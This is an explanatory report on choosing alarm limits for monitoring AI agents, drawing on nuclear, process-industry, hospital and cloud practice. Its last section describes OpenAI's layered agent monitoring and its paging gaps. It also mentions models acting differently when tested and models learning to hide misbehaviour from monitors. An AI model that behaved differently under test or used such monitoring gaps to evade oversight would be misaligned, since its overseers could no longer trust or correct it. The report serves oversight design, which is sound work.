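US nuclear plants operate under technical specifications, a set of limits that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) approves. The main rule, section 50.36 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR, *Technical specifications*), requires three kinds of limit for reactors.

| Limit | What it covers | Required action |
|---|---|---|
| Safety limit | Important process variables, to protect the physical barriers that hold in radioactivity | Shut down, notify the NRC, review the cause, and restart only with the NRC's permission |
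| Limiting safety system setting | The value at which automatic protection starts, early enough to keep the variable within its safety limit | If the protection doesn't work as required, take appropriate action, which may include a shutdown, then notify the NRC and review the cause |
| Limiting condition for operation | The lowest equipment performance needed for safe operation | Shut down, or follow a permitted remedy until the plant meets the condition again |

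The limits come from a safety analysis of the plant, and applicants have to summarize the reasons for them. In one NRC example, if the analysis uses a maximum pressure of 1,325 pounds per square inch in the reactor's cooling system, the limit is also 1,325. The automatic setting has to be lower, for the same reason the fuel tank's alarms are set below its overfill level.

A limiting condition for operation can require a plant to shut down even when it is running normally. In a letter to plant operators, the NRC explained that these conditions generally require every redundant part of a safety system to be in working order. Suppose a reactor has two emergency pumps. If one breaks, the other could still cool the reactor, but a second failure would leave no cooling. The plant therefore has to follow the permitted remedy, such as repairing the pump within a fixed time, or shut down. NASA waived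 a similar rule for the Shuttle's booster joints.

Section 50.36 also requires such a condition for control-room instruments that detect significant damage to the barrier around the reactor's coolant. If those instruments stop working, operators can't take the absence of a warning as evidence that the barrier is sound.

The document agent's company could adopt this idea without knowing what anomaly score is dangerous. It could let the agent run only if the monitor has produced a reading in the last 24 hours, someone on shift has permission to pause the agent, and the earlier version is ready for a rollback. If the monitor fails on a Friday evening, a permitted remedy might be to have a person approve every change to a customer record until Monday, so that the company doesn't have to stop all work.

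### Who may change a limit

A nuclear plant can't loosen these limits on its own, because they are attached to its operating license. According to a 1974 guide to fuel reprocessing plants on the NRC's website, the Commission must approve changes to the technical specifications in advance. For plants licensed under newer rules, eCFR's *Maintaining capabilities and availability of structures, systems, and components* requires controls that identify who has authority to change the plant's equipment configuration. Every part of the organization affected by a change must be formally notified of the change and approve it.

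In the process industries, companies mostly control changes themselves through a procedure called management of change. ISA warns that a good alarm system may deteriorate without such a procedure, or as sensors and process conditions change. IChemE suggests replaying the alarms of the past month or year to see how a proposed change would have affected them. This predicts the number of alarms well, but if the period contained no serious fault, it can't show whether the new limit would still catch one.

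The formula for the limit can also be used to check a proposed increase. Raising the limit is justified only if the unsafe value has gone up, or if the fastest rise, the response time or the measurement error has gone down. For example, if new software cuts the time to detect and respond from five hours to two, the limit on unauthorized actions can rise from 1.3% to 1.6%. A customer's deadline doesn't justify an increase, because it changes none of the four numbers. People can still argue dishonestly about the numbers, but they have to say which one changed, so others can check the claim.

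Operators also need a way to quiet a faulty alarm temporarily. Many control systems let them "shelve" it, which suppresses the alarm for a limited time and then restores it automatically. This is better than a permanent change that everybody forgets. But an expiry date isn't enough, because a temporary exception can be renewed repeatedly. The NASA manager who waived the launch constraint did so separately for six flights in a row. The document agent's company could let the shift lead shelve an alarm once and require approval from someone outside the team to shelve it again.

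### Paging and safety cases in software

Google's site reliability engineering approach includes a rule much like ISA's: a system should page people only when they need to act. If the right response is always the same, a program should carry it out.

Google's target for interruptions is much lower. Its handbook allows about two incidents per 12-hour shift, because finding the cause, fixing it and writing it up takes around six hours per incident. A control-room operator could get 72 alarms in the same time under the process-industry target. Checking a suspicious session of the document agent might take ten minutes or a whole day, so neither target applies automatically.

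Google's engineers also set limits by working backwards from a result they want to avoid. Suppose a company promises that 99.9% of a service's requests will succeed over 30 days. The 0.1% that may fail is the service's error budget. In a widely used scheme, the system pages someone if the service uses 2% of the monthly budget in one hour. That is an error rate of 1.44%, which would use up the whole budget in 50 hours. A slower failure that uses 5% in six hours also triggers a page, while one that uses 10% in three days creates a ticket. The company chose the 0.1% limit itself, and exceeding it has no physical effect.

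UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous vehicles first published in 2020, ties limits to safety claims. The maker has to write a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is acceptably safe. A safety performance indicator is a metric with a threshold that tests a claim in that argument. For example, the maker might claim that the car comes too close to pedestrians at most a certain number of times per million miles. If the car exceeds that number, the claim is false even if nobody has been hurt, and the maker has to fix either the car or the argument.

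The same approach could work for the document agent. Suppose the company's safety case claims that the agent opens the wrong customer's files in at most one session in 100,000. At 10,000 sessions a day, that allows an average of one such session every ten days. Five or more in ten days would be strong evidence against the claim, because even at the maximum rate claimed, that would happen in only about one ten-day period in 270. But such an indicator can test only the claims that someone thought to include in the safety case.

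### Where AI systems differ

The tank rule starts from an unsafe value, the level at which fuel spills, but for many AI metrics nobody knows such a value. No one can say at what anomaly score the document agent starts to do harm, and a bad session may even have a low score. The company should first try a different metric, such as unauthorized actions or money lost, for which it can say how much would be too much. It can also promise to stay under a chosen maximum, as Google does with its error budget. If it has only the anomaly score, it can set a statistical limit based on how many false alarms it can tolerate, but it should call the limit provisional and set a date to review it.

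The rule also requires an estimate of the fastest credible rise in the metric. A pump's maximum flow provides one, but an AI agent's error rate can jump from 0.5% to 50% in one update. If the unauthorized-action rate could rise by 0.5 percentage points an hour instead of 0.1, the formula would give a limit of −0.7%, which is below zero, so no alarm could protect the company in time.

A company can limit how fast losses grow by restricting what the agent can do. Suppose an agent can pay at most $10,000 of invoices an hour, the company can absorb a loss of $60,000, and staff need five hours to respond. Even if every payment went wrong, the company would lose at most $50,000 during the response. The alarm should therefore sound by the time $10,000 of payments look suspicious, or earlier if the monitor misses some bad payments. Halving the hourly cap would raise the alarm limit to $35,000.

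Gradual releases help for the same reason. If a new version handles 1% of the work and a tenth of its actions are unauthorized, it adds 0.1 percentage points to the overall rate. The company has to measure the new version separately, because the problem would barely show in the overall rate. Neither precaution helps with a single action that does irreversible damage, such as deleting the only copy of a contract. For actions like that, the company has to require approval beforehand or remove the system's permission to take them.

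Updates cause a further problem because they can change what a score means. For example, an update that lowers all of the document agent's scores can leave a limit of 18 too high. Process plants have a milder version of this problem. *Applying Alarm Management* (Alford et al., 2019) points out that a plant with several operating states may need different alarm limits for each. But the engineers usually know which state the plant is in, and a pressure of ten bar is the same pressure in every state.

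An update to the agent or its monitor should therefore count as a change to the limit, even if the number stays at 18. Before the release, the company can test the new version on a fixed set of documents, some with deliberate faults, and set the limit again. If only the scoring program has changed, it is enough to run the new program on old session records. If the agent has changed, it has to process the documents again, because it may call different tools and produce different records.

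If an outside provider can update a company's model without telling it, the company could run the model on a fixed set of documents every day, much as nuclear plants must regularly test and calibrate their equipment. If the scores shift by more than an agreed amount, the alarm limit is no longer valid, and the company can treat this as an unmet limiting condition.

The other requirements need little change because none of them depends on knowing the unsafe value. An alarm on an AI system still needs a response, a person with the authority to carry it out, a record of the reasoning, regular tests and control over changes. The British regulator's estimate that operators fail 1 time in 10 is less likely to apply, since it describes well-designed systems in established industries, and reviewers of AI agents may have had little training or practice. The document agent's company can measure its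 own failure rate with drills like the fuel company's. It could plant a harmless fault on a random night, then record whether anyone paused the agent and how long it took.

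## What limits do hospitals and machine-learning services use, and what do the rules ask?

In hospitals and machine-learning services, developers mostly set the published limits on AI metrics to keep false alarms rare, or borrow a rule of thumb from another field. Unlike the limits for fuel tank alarms, these are seldom based on a known harm. Laws and official guidance call for monitoring, and often for a plan, but let companies and hospitals choose the numbers.

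### Chest X-ray AI at two NHS trusts

*Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* describes a trial of monitoring software at two large hospital groups in Britain's National Health Service. The researchers ran two commercial AI products on stored chest X-rays, 898 at the first site and 564 at the second, to simulate live use. The software tracked how unusual the images were, how often each AI reported each abnormality, and how often human readers accepted the AI's results. It had no record of the correct diagnoses.

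For the AI's reports, the researchers used a risk-adjusted CUSUM, a version of the cumulative chart that allows for differences between patients. From baseline cases, they estimated the probability $p$ that the AI would report a given abnormality in a patient of a certain age and sex. The chart looks for a doubling of the odds, which would raise this probability to $2p/(1+p)$. Each X-ray adds the logarithm of how much more likely its result is with doubled odds than with unchanged ones:

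$$\ln\frac{2}{1+p} \text{ for a positive result,} \qquad -\ln(1+p) \text{ for a negative one}$$

If $p$ is 10%, a positive result adds 0.60 and a negative one subtracts 0.10. If $p$ is 50%, a positive adds 0.29 and a negative subtracts 0.41. So if the hospital starts seeing older patients, the extra positives that come with age shouldn't trigger a signal. A second chart for each abnormality is used to detect halved odds.

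The researchers set the limits before looking for drift. For each chart, they simulated 5,000 series in which nothing had changed and chose the limit that about 5% of them crossed. Each chart therefore has about a 5% chance of a false alarm over a series as long as the study's, which had at most 898 images. A hospital that takes 300 chest X-rays a day would reach that number in three days. With the same limits, each chart would give roughly six false alarms a year.

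The charts signaled four times at the first site. One product began to report a type of lung opacity more often and two abnormalities of the aorta less often, and the other reported more masses in the middle of the chest. The researchers didn't correct for the number of charts, and they acknowledge that some signals may be due to chance. With a 5% false alarm probability per chart, 80 charts would give four false signals on average. Two products that each looked for 20 abnormalities would need 80 charts. Even a real signal would be ambiguous, because the AI also reports more masses if more patients have them.

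The image monitor used Hotelling's $T^2$, which has the same formula as the Mahalanobis distance. With 27 features, the typical value is about 27. The study's limit was 53.3, and 78 of the 898 images exceeded it, compared with the 2 or so expected if the features followed a bell curve. The researchers sensibly didn't assume a bell curve and based the limit on the 90th percentile of the scores in resampled sets of images. Because they then applied the limit to the same images, it was bound to flag somewhat under a tenth of them.

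Most of the flagged images had a quality problem, usually poor positioning. The study doesn't report how many of the other 820 images had similar problems, so it can't show how well the limit separates good images from bad ones.

The researchers could not analyze either of these monitors at the second site because the software kept raw data for only 30 days, and they tried to extract the data after that. Similarly, if the data behind an alarm limit are lost, staff can't investigate old alarms or check whether the limit is still appropriate.

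Four readers at each site reviewed 180 X-rays over ten sessions and accepted or rejected the AI's results. At the second site, a statistical model of all four readers found that acceptance rose from about 70% to a little over 80%. This might be automation bias, in which people rely too much on a machine, or the readers might have learned that the AI was usually right. No reader crossed the control limits on their individual chart. Both analyses can be correct, since a small trend is easier to detect in four readers' combined answers than in one reader's.

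None of these limits has a defined response, so the software has no alarms yet in the process industry's sense. The researchers left it to future work to set and test "escalation thresholds", the levels at which someone would have to intervene. That is reasonable for a feasibility study, and it is still more monitoring than in the many hospitals where, as the radiologist interviews found, nobody monitors the AI. *High Time for Pathology AI* (Yousef, Attia and colleagues, 2026) recommends fixing escalation thresholds in advance for each intended use of pathology AI, which examines images of tissue.

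### Drift bands for a sepsis model

*AEGIS* (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, 2026) connects its limits to decisions. It is a set of rules for medical AI that developers retrain as new data arrive. After each retraining, a program decides whether the new version may be released and, separately, whether to raise an alarm about the version already in use.

The main example is a model that identifies patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The drift score is the share of 34 patient measurements whose distribution has shifted, based on a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test of each measurement with a Bonferroni correction. The program checks the release conditions in this table from top to bottom and stops at the first that applies.

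| Condition | Decision on the new version |
|---|---|
| Sensitivity (the share of sepsis cases caught) below 0.65 | Reject |
| Sensitivity below 0.66, or more than 0.015 below the first version's | Clinical review |
| Drift score from 0.30 to 0.70 | Conditional approval, with closer monitoring |
| None of these | Approve |

The alarm about the version in use goes off if the drift score is above 0.90 or that version's performance drops enough. The full rules also cover other performance measures.

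The researchers ran the program for an initial version and ten rounds of retraining. The first five rounds used data only from one hospital, the drift score was 0.000 each time, and the program approved every version. The researchers designed the next five rounds to test the other decisions. Data from a second hospital gave a drift score of 0.412 and a conditional approval, although sensitivity had gone up. In the following round the drift score returned to 0.000, but sensitivity was 0.021 below the first version's, so the program flagged the new version for clinical review. When the researchers badly corrupted 25,000 records, sensitivity fell to 0.428, and the program rejected the new version and raised an alarm about the old one.

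This shows that the program follows its rules, but it is little evidence that 0.30, 0.70 and 0.90 are good limits. Afdideh and colleagues write that they derived these limits from the variation in drift scores during the initial version and the first five rounds, but all of those scores were zero. A limit of 0.05 would have produced no false alarms in that period either, so the baseline gives no reason to prefer 0.30. They also tried starting the conditional band at different points between 0.25 and 0.40, which changed no decisions because no score in the experiment was between 0.03 and 0.41.

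The researchers also deliberately left a gap between 0.70 and 0.90 to keep the program from switching back and forth between responses. If 14 of the 34 measurements have shifted, the program approves the new version only conditionally. Oddly, if 27 have shifted, the score is 0.79, which triggers neither closer monitoring nor the drift alarm, so the program approves the new version without conditions unless performance has also dropped.

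A separate test on real differences between the two hospitals shows how much the 0.30 limit depends on batch size. The researchers drew 100 batches of each size from each hospital.

| Patients per batch | Average drift score, same hospital | Average drift score, other hospital | Other-hospital batches detected at 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.000 | 0.083 | 0% |
| 100 | 0.001 | 0.153 | 0% |
| 200 | 0.001 | 0.266 | 11% |
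| 500 | 0.001 | 0.396 | 100% |
| 1,000 | 0.002 | 0.538 | 100% |

The difference between the hospitals is the same in every row, but larger batches make it easier for each test to detect. With 100 patients, the score separated the two hospitals almost perfectly (AUROC 1.00), yet the limit of 0.30 caught none of the batches. A much lower limit would have caught nearly all of them. Afdideh and colleagues conclude that small batches need either a lower limit or evidence accumulated over several batches. Although no same-hospital batch crossed 0.30, they warn that the true false alarm rate may not be exactly zero.

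The sensitivity floor of 0.65 has a better basis because it comes from systematic reviews of the early-warning scores that hospitals already use. A model below it would catch fewer cases than existing practice. The tolerance of 0.015 is harder to apply reliably. When the researchers repeatedly resampled the test patients, the decision to ask for a clinical review held in only 59% of the samples.

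In their second example, a model that outlines brain tumors, the limit is the model's score on the previous batch of scans, and the alarm sounds whenever the newest batch scores lower. In the third round, the average overlap with the experts' outlines fell from 0.748 to 0.745, and the alarm sounded. With about 200 scans in a batch and the reported variation between patients, an average is typically off by about 0.02, so a drop of 0.003 is well within chance variation. Even if nothing changed, about half of all batches would score lower than the one before, and staff would soon learn to ignore the alarm.

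The researchers call all their thresholds illustrative and say that, for real use, a manufacturer must derive each one from a formal hazard analysis under ISO 14971, the risk-management standard for medical devices, or from published clinical benchmarks. A hospital that copied the numbers would therefore be using limits that nobody has justified. The most useful part of AEGIS is probably its structure, which specifies a response for each level and assesses the new version separately from the one in use.

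### The population stability index and its borrowed limits

The most widely borrowed drift limits are those for the population stability index (PSI), the binned drift statistic that gave many false alarms on small batches of census data. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) reports that credit-scoring analysts read a PSI below 0.1 as no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 as a small change, and 0.25 or more as a substantial change. *Metric Hub* (2026), a library of data-quality measures for medical AI, gives the same rule but sets the upper threshold at 0.2 instead of 0.25. It also gives PSI's range as zero to infinity, which makes it another unbounded score.

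Yurdakul (2018), in *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index*, points out that banks use these limits without reference to error rates, meaning how often a limit gives a false alarm or misses a real shift. The error rates can be calculated. If the two samples' shares in each bin, $p_i$ and $q_i$, are similar, then $\ln(q_i/p_i)$ is close to $(q_i - p_i)/p_i$, and the index becomes

$$\text{PSI} \approx \sum_i \frac{(q_i - p_i)^2}{p_i}$$

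This is the sum in Pearson's chi-square test, before multiplying by the sample size. So if both samples come from the same distribution, with $N$ records in one, $M$ in the other and $B$ bins,

$$\text{PSI} \approx \left(\frac{1}{N} + \frac{1}{M}\right)\chi^2_{B-1}$$

where $\chi^2_{B-1}$ is a chi-square variable with $B-1$ degrees of freedom. Its average is $B-1$. With ten bins, PSI therefore averages 9 × (1/100 + 1/100) = 0.18 for two samples of 100, even when nothing has changed. For two samples of 10,000, it averages 0.0018. The table gives approximate results for ten bins without any drift.

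| Records in each sample | Average PSI | Chance of reaching 0.1 | Chance of reaching 0.25 | Limit with a 5% false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.18 | 83% | 19% | 0.34 |
| 500 | 0.036 | 0.3% | Practically 0 | 0.068 |
| 10,000 | 0.0018 | Practically 0 | Practically 0 | 0.0034 |

Even 0.25 is too low with 100 records, whereas the 5% limit with 10,000 is about one-thirtieth of 0.1. More bins also raise the index. With 20 bins and 100 records in each sample, it would average 0.38 without any drift. *The Population Resemblance Statistic* (2023) describes how the usual limits lead banks to rebuild their models too often when samples are small and not often enough when they are large.

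The limits do have some meaning for large samples, because PSI then mostly reflects the size of the shift and hardly depends on chance. If a variable follows a bell curve and only its average moves, PSI is roughly the square of the shift in standard deviations. A PSI of 0.1 then corresponds to a shift of about a third of a standard deviation, and 0.25 to about half. If patients' ages have a standard deviation of 15 years, the average age has shifted by about 5 years at the first limit and 7.5 at the second. The people monitoring a particular model could decide whether shifts of that size matter for it.

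Replacing the fixed limits with a significance test creates the opposite problem, because with large samples the test can flag shifts that barely affect performance. With 10,000 patients in each sample, a one-year shift in average age would usually be significant at the 5% level, but few models would perform much worse because of it.

*The Population Resemblance Statistic* proposes a different index, with limits that depend on the sample size, the number of categories and the analyst's sensitivity to shifts. PSI limits can be set the same way. If an analyst will tolerate a true shift of 0.1 and wants at most a 5% chance of an alarm at that level, the limit should be about 0.12 with 10,000 records in each sample and about 0.5 with 100. The second limit is so much higher because 100 records are too few to tell a tolerable shift from one several times as large.

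Even a well-calculated limit on PSI can miss the change that matters. Suppose the share of documents with hidden instructions among those the document agent receives rises from 1% to 5%. For this yes-or-no variable, the index is

$$0.04 \times \ln\frac{0.05}{0.01} - 0.04 \times \ln\frac{0.95}{0.99} \approx 0.066$$

A fivefold increase in a dangerous kind of document would count as no substantial change.

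A borrowed limit of 0.1 or 0.25 can therefore roughly indicate how far a variable has moved, provided both samples have at least several hundred records. It is reasonable to use it as a provisional warning limit that prompts someone to investigate. Like other drift alarms, it shouldn't trigger retraining or a shutdown by itself.

### Incidents that monitors didn't report

Cloud services can monitor the share of requests that fail, which is an easier metric and one that engineers have long used. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, give an example from Microsoft, where most of them worked. A monitor marks a service as unhealthy and opens a high-severity incident if more than 4% of its calls failed in the past 60 minutes. The incident report lists the most common errors and links to a troubleshooting guide. In this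 example, the errors included expired access keys, so engineers could see the cause at once.

This alarm has a limit, a time window, a severity and instructions for the response, which is much of what a safety engineer would ask for. The study gives no reason for the 4% limit. Under the scheme that pages someone when a service uses 2% of its monthly error budget in an hour, a 4% limit would suit a service that promises to complete about 99.7% of requests, but it would be too high for one that promises 99.9%.

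Chen and colleagues compared incidents in Microsoft's generative-AI services from June 2020 to February 2024 with incidents in its other cloud services.

| | Generative AI | Other services |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents that people reported, not monitors | 38.3% | 13.7% |
| Monitor-reported incidents that were false alarms | 11.0% | 3.8% |
| Different monitors per 100 monitor-reported incidents | 25.9 | 74.4 |
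| Average time to limit the damage (in the study's own units) | 1.12 | 0.65 |

The false alarm figures are shares of reported incidents, so they aren't comparable with the false alarm rates elsewhere, which are shares of normal cases. The monitors did well on this measure. Almost nine in ten of their reports on generative AI described real incidents, compared with fewer than one in a hundred alarms from the document agent's original session limit.

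Missed incidents were the larger problem. Lowering the 4% limit would catch some of them, but not failures that don't count as failed requests. The researchers give the example of a faulty processor that makes a model produce gibberish. The service returns an answer without any error, so the failure rate stays the same and the problem goes unnoticed until a user complains. Among the severe incidents they examined closely, 14.5% involved invalid answers or malfunctioning content filters. To catch these, a company needs to measure the quality of the answers, and it is much harder to set a limit for quality than for a failure rate.

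Relying on people to report incidents also slows the response. Incidents reported by a monitor reached the right team on the first attempt in 90.7% of cases, and engineers limited the damage sooner than when a person reported the incident. This is partly because many automatic reports come with a guide.

The records leave out any failure that neither a monitor nor a person noticed, so the 38.3% isn't the share of all failures that monitors missed. The figure also describes a single company, and almost half of the generative-AI services were still in development or preview. The data end in February 2024, and Microsoft's monitors may have improved a good deal since.

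### What laws and official guidance demand

The European Union's AI Act sets binding rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. The older Medical Devices Regulation also covers medical AI. In the United States, NIST publishes a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issues guidance on AI in medical devices.

| Rule | Whom it addresses | What it asks for |
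|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 26 | Organizations that use a high-risk system | Monitoring, without a numerical limit |
| AI Act, Article 72 | Providers of high-risk systems | A monitoring plan, without a numerical limit |
| AI Act, Article 73 | The same providers | A report after a serious incident, with deadlines |
| Medical Devices Regulation, Annex III | Device manufacturers | A plan with threshold values that the manufacturer chooses |
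| NIST framework, Measure 2.4 | Any organization, voluntarily | Monitoring only |
| FDA guidance on change control plans | Manufacturers that want approval for future updates | A plan with acceptance criteria that the manufacturer proposes |

Article 26 of the AI Act requires users of a high-risk system to monitor it according to the provider's instructions. If they have reason to think that it presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must inform the provider and the authorities without undue delay and suspend its use. The article doesn't define what counts as a reason. Without a written alarm limit to show when it should assess the risk, a hospital could watch a metric rise for months and sincerely believe that it had no reason to act.

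The same article requires users to keep the automatic system logs they control for at least six months. The X-ray monitoring software kept its raw data for 30 days, which would probably be too short if those data counted as such logs.

Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyze data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime, following a documented plan. Article 9 requires them to test the system before release against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit its purpose, but Article 72 doesn't require such thresholds after release. A provider could still reuse its test thresholds as alarm limits, and users can compare their own results with the accuracy that the provider must declare under Article 15.

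The numbers in Article 73 are reporting deadlines. A provider must report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it, within 10 days if someone has died, and within 2 days if it seriously disrupts critical infrastructure. Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and breaches of fundamental-rights law. A tripled drift statistic is not a serious incident, so the duty to report usually begins after the harm that an alarm limit is meant to prevent.

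These duties were due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2, 2026, but the EU postponed them that summer. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring, and August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules.

For medical AI, Annex III of the Medical Devices Regulation already requires a manufacturer's plan for monitoring a device on the market to include "suitable indicators and threshold values" for reassessing whether the benefits still outweigh the risks. This is the closest any of these rules comes to requiring an alarm limit, but the annex gives no values, and crossing a threshold leads to a reassessment rather than a particular action.

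Measure 2.4 of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework calls for organizations to monitor how an AI system and its components behave in production. The accompanying playbook suggests control limits as one way to find anomalies and recommends checking that alerts are in place. Manage 4.1 calls for a monitoring plan that covers incident response and change management. NIST deliberately doesn't prescribe how much risk an organization should tolerate, so nobody can derive an alarm limit from the framework.

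NIST's newer report on monitoring deployed AI, published in March 2026, doesn't fill this gap. Rao and colleagues present it as a catalogue of gaps, barriers and open questions. Workshop participants complained that they had no standards to monitor against, and that each use of AI has its own way of calculating metrics, which makes it hard to build shared tools. These differences also explain why a regulator can't simply publish a number, since a limit of 0.1 on a drift score means little if two hospitals calculate the score with different batch sizes.

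The FDA's guidance on predetermined change control plans, reissued in August 2025, lets a manufacturer get approval for future updates in advance. As Afdideh and colleagues explain, the manufacturer specifies the permitted changes and the criteria for making them, and updates within those bounds need no further submission. These criteria will usually include numerical limits, such as a minimum sensitivity. The guidance isn't binding, but a manufacturer needs an approved plan to make updates this way.

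Those limits are used to decide whether a new version is good enough to release, not when to withdraw an old one that is slowly getting worse. A maker that never updates its AI device needs no such plan. The FDA's database of adverse events won't necessarily reveal the decline either. Afdideh and colleagues cite a study of 943 reports on 823 AI devices, which found that the database has no place to record drift because drift isn't an adverse event.

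In September 2025, the FDA asked the public how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use, including what should trigger a closer assessment and how to respond. It said the request set no new expectations.

The document agent is probably not a high-risk system under the AI Act, and it is not a medical device. The company using it could follow all of these rules that apply without setting an alarm limit. If the company used the agent to screen job applications, it would have to monitor the agent from December 2027, but it would still have to work out the alarm limit itself.

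## What limits do frontier AI developers use for their agents?

Frontier developers are the few companies that build the most capable AI models. In a series of posts from August to December 2026, one of them, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, described how it monitors its own agents. The limits it has published are mostly times and actions rather than scores. For example, it pauses an agent if an alarm isn't cleared within 30 minutes.

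### Limits on abilities and limits on behavior

Frontier developers are better known for capability thresholds than for alarm limits. Their safety frameworks list dangerous abilities, such as carrying out serious cyberattacks, and describe what the company will do if a model turns out to have them. The company tests for these abilities before a release or between releases, whereas an alarm limit applies to what an agent is doing now.

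Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that in August, after internal tests, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had "critical" cyber capabilities. It expanded its safety testing and paused internal activities that didn't meet stricter security requirements. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it also extended its monitoring to all use of Astra with tools. The capability threshold changed what OpenAI had to monitor, but didn't determine which monitoring results should trigger an alarm.

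The two kinds of limit are still connected, because a more capable agent can probably do damage faster. A capability test can therefore help estimate the fastest credible rise in harm, which is one term in the safety engineer's formula.

Agents still need live limits after pre-release testing, because tests miss some failures. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks. Staff saw new kinds of failure that the existing tests hadn't caught, and the company paused access.

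A developer also can't copy a failure rate from tests into a live limit. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* mentions a study of models that often reason about what a test is looking for. These models heeded warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Suppose such a model ignores warnings in 4% of tests but only 1% of real sessions. If the developer sets the limit at 5%, just above the test result, the real rate could grow fivefold before an alarm.

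### From probes to people

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 29, 2026) lists four layers of monitoring followed by a human response. Diario TI's *OpenAI*, a Spanish-language account of that post, explains what each layer does.

The first layer consists of activation probes, small classifiers that check the model's internal activity for worrying patterns. In the second, a language model reviews the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use. In the third, an investigating agent can read the full history and run code in an isolated environment. For sensitive work, a fourth layer compares the transcript with network records and other data before deciding whether to alert a person.

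OpenAI tunes the probes to catch as much as possible, even if this causes false alarms. That fits the decision rule from signal detection theory, since a false alarm at this stage only uses some extra computing. Later stages can require more evidence because they may interrupt a person or stop a training run. In August, OpenAI estimated that monitoring used about 20% as much computing as the activity it covered.

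The company is still assessing whether the probes recognize unfamiliar kinds of misbehavior. It therefore also sends the reviewer model a random 5% of the activity that the probes don't flag. If software picks whole sessions at random, and a new kind of misbehavior occurs in $k$ sessions that the probes miss, the chance that the sample includes at least one of them is

$$1 - 0.95^k$$

The chance that the sample includes at least one bad session is 5% if there is only one, about 50% if there are 14, and 95% if there are 59. The sample is therefore more useful for measuring how much the probes miss than for catching a rare event. If the reviewer model found three bad sessions in the sample, the probes would have missed roughly 60 in total.

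NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* reports that two kinds of activity skip the probes and go straight to the reviewer model: frontier reinforcement learning, which trains the most capable models with rewards, and internal use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In the third layer, a security investigator looks for cases that need intervention, and a separate alignment investigator looks for behavior worth studying. This resembles having an action limit and a warning limit, but the investigators look for different things rather than different values of one score.

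### Thirty minutes to clear an alert

The August post contains OpenAI's clearest alarm rule. If the monitoring system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. The teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the flag is false. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes the pause as immediate.

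OpenAI's rule includes a defined response, which industrial standards require for every alarm. It also requires work to stop when the evidence is ambiguous, whereas NASA usually went ahead with the next flight in that situation.

This can stop work needlessly. Suppose a team gets ten false top-priority alerts a week and clears nine of them in time. The tenth causes a needless pause every week. If the team could clear only half, it would have five needless pauses a week and a strong incentive to accept weaker evidence. The August post doesn't define "conclusively", and the researchers whose work would stop are among the people who decide. A written record of the evidence behind each cleared alert would let someone outside the team check whether the standard had dropped.

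An agent can also run for longer than 30 minutes before a pause. In August, OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors surfacing a concern. With another 30 minutes for the decision, an agent could continue for an hour. By October, top-priority alerts usually arrived within 15 minutes, according to Diario TI, which brings the total to about 45 minutes. An agent that takes 1,000 actions an hour would take 750 in that time. Like any alarm that depends on a human response, the rule offers little protection against a single irreversible action.

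Diario TI reports that, because of false alarms, only alerts from frontier training can trigger a page at any hour. Paging for other activity is limited to working hours, except for internal Codex use, where it is off. If working hours end at 6 p.m. on Friday and resume at 9 a.m. on Monday, an alert could wait 63 hours.

An automatic pause would close this gap. Diario TI reports that OpenAI is still building one, which would stop the activity if nobody dismisses a critical alert within 30 minutes. A Ukrainian report, РБК-Україна's *ШІ може зламати систему зсередини*, says the system can already stop affected work automatically. Diario TI's account is more detailed and probably more reliable on this point.

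### Public times and undisclosed scores

| What the limit controls | What OpenAI has made public |
|---|---|
| Random checks of activity that the probes don't flag | 5% |
| Time from detection to alert | A goal of 30 minutes in August, usually within 15 minutes for top-priority alerts by October |
| Time to establish that a top-priority flag is false | 30 minutes, then a pause |
| Interval between reviews of frontier training and internal Codex use | The end of each turn, with a planned maximum of 30 minutes |
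| Probe score that sends activity to the next stage | No figure in the August post or in press accounts of the October one |
| Evidence that makes a violation "likely" | No numerical definition in the same sources |

Keeping the scores private makes sense because someone who wants to misuse a model could try to stay just below a published limit. But outsiders then can't tell whether OpenAI has raised a limit or, if it has, whether it did so in response to new safety evidence or pressure to release a product.

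OpenAI could publish how often its monitors catch planted incidents without revealing any scores. Diario TI notes that the company tests them on recorded incidents, simulated attacks and artificial transcripts, but doesn't give the detection rates. Rates on real activity are harder to obtain. According to IT Brief UK, OpenAI said it couldn't yet confidently measure how much misbehavior an earlier version of the system missed in open-ended real use.

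During reinforcement learning, OpenAI tracks how often its monitors flag misaligned behavior, a metric that closely resembles a drift statistic. It uses the trend to help decide whether to continue, modify or pause a run. In its December post, OpenAI doesn't specify what rate would justify each decision. It may have internal limits, but if it doesn't, researchers who watch the flag rate rise slowly are in much the same position as the engineers who watched erosion on the Shuttle's O-rings.

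A falling flag rate can also be misleading. If a company trains a model to avoid flags, the rate may fall because the model behaves better or because it has learned to hide what it does. For this reason, OpenAI doesn't change a training sample's reward or remove the sample when a monitor flags it.

Changing the monitor can also change the measured rate. OpenAI found that monitors based on its GPT-5.6 Sol model caught significantly more cases than those based on two related models, though this was partly because OpenAI had tuned the instructions for Sol. A developer that switches to a better monitor therefore needs a new baseline.

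### The July and September incidents

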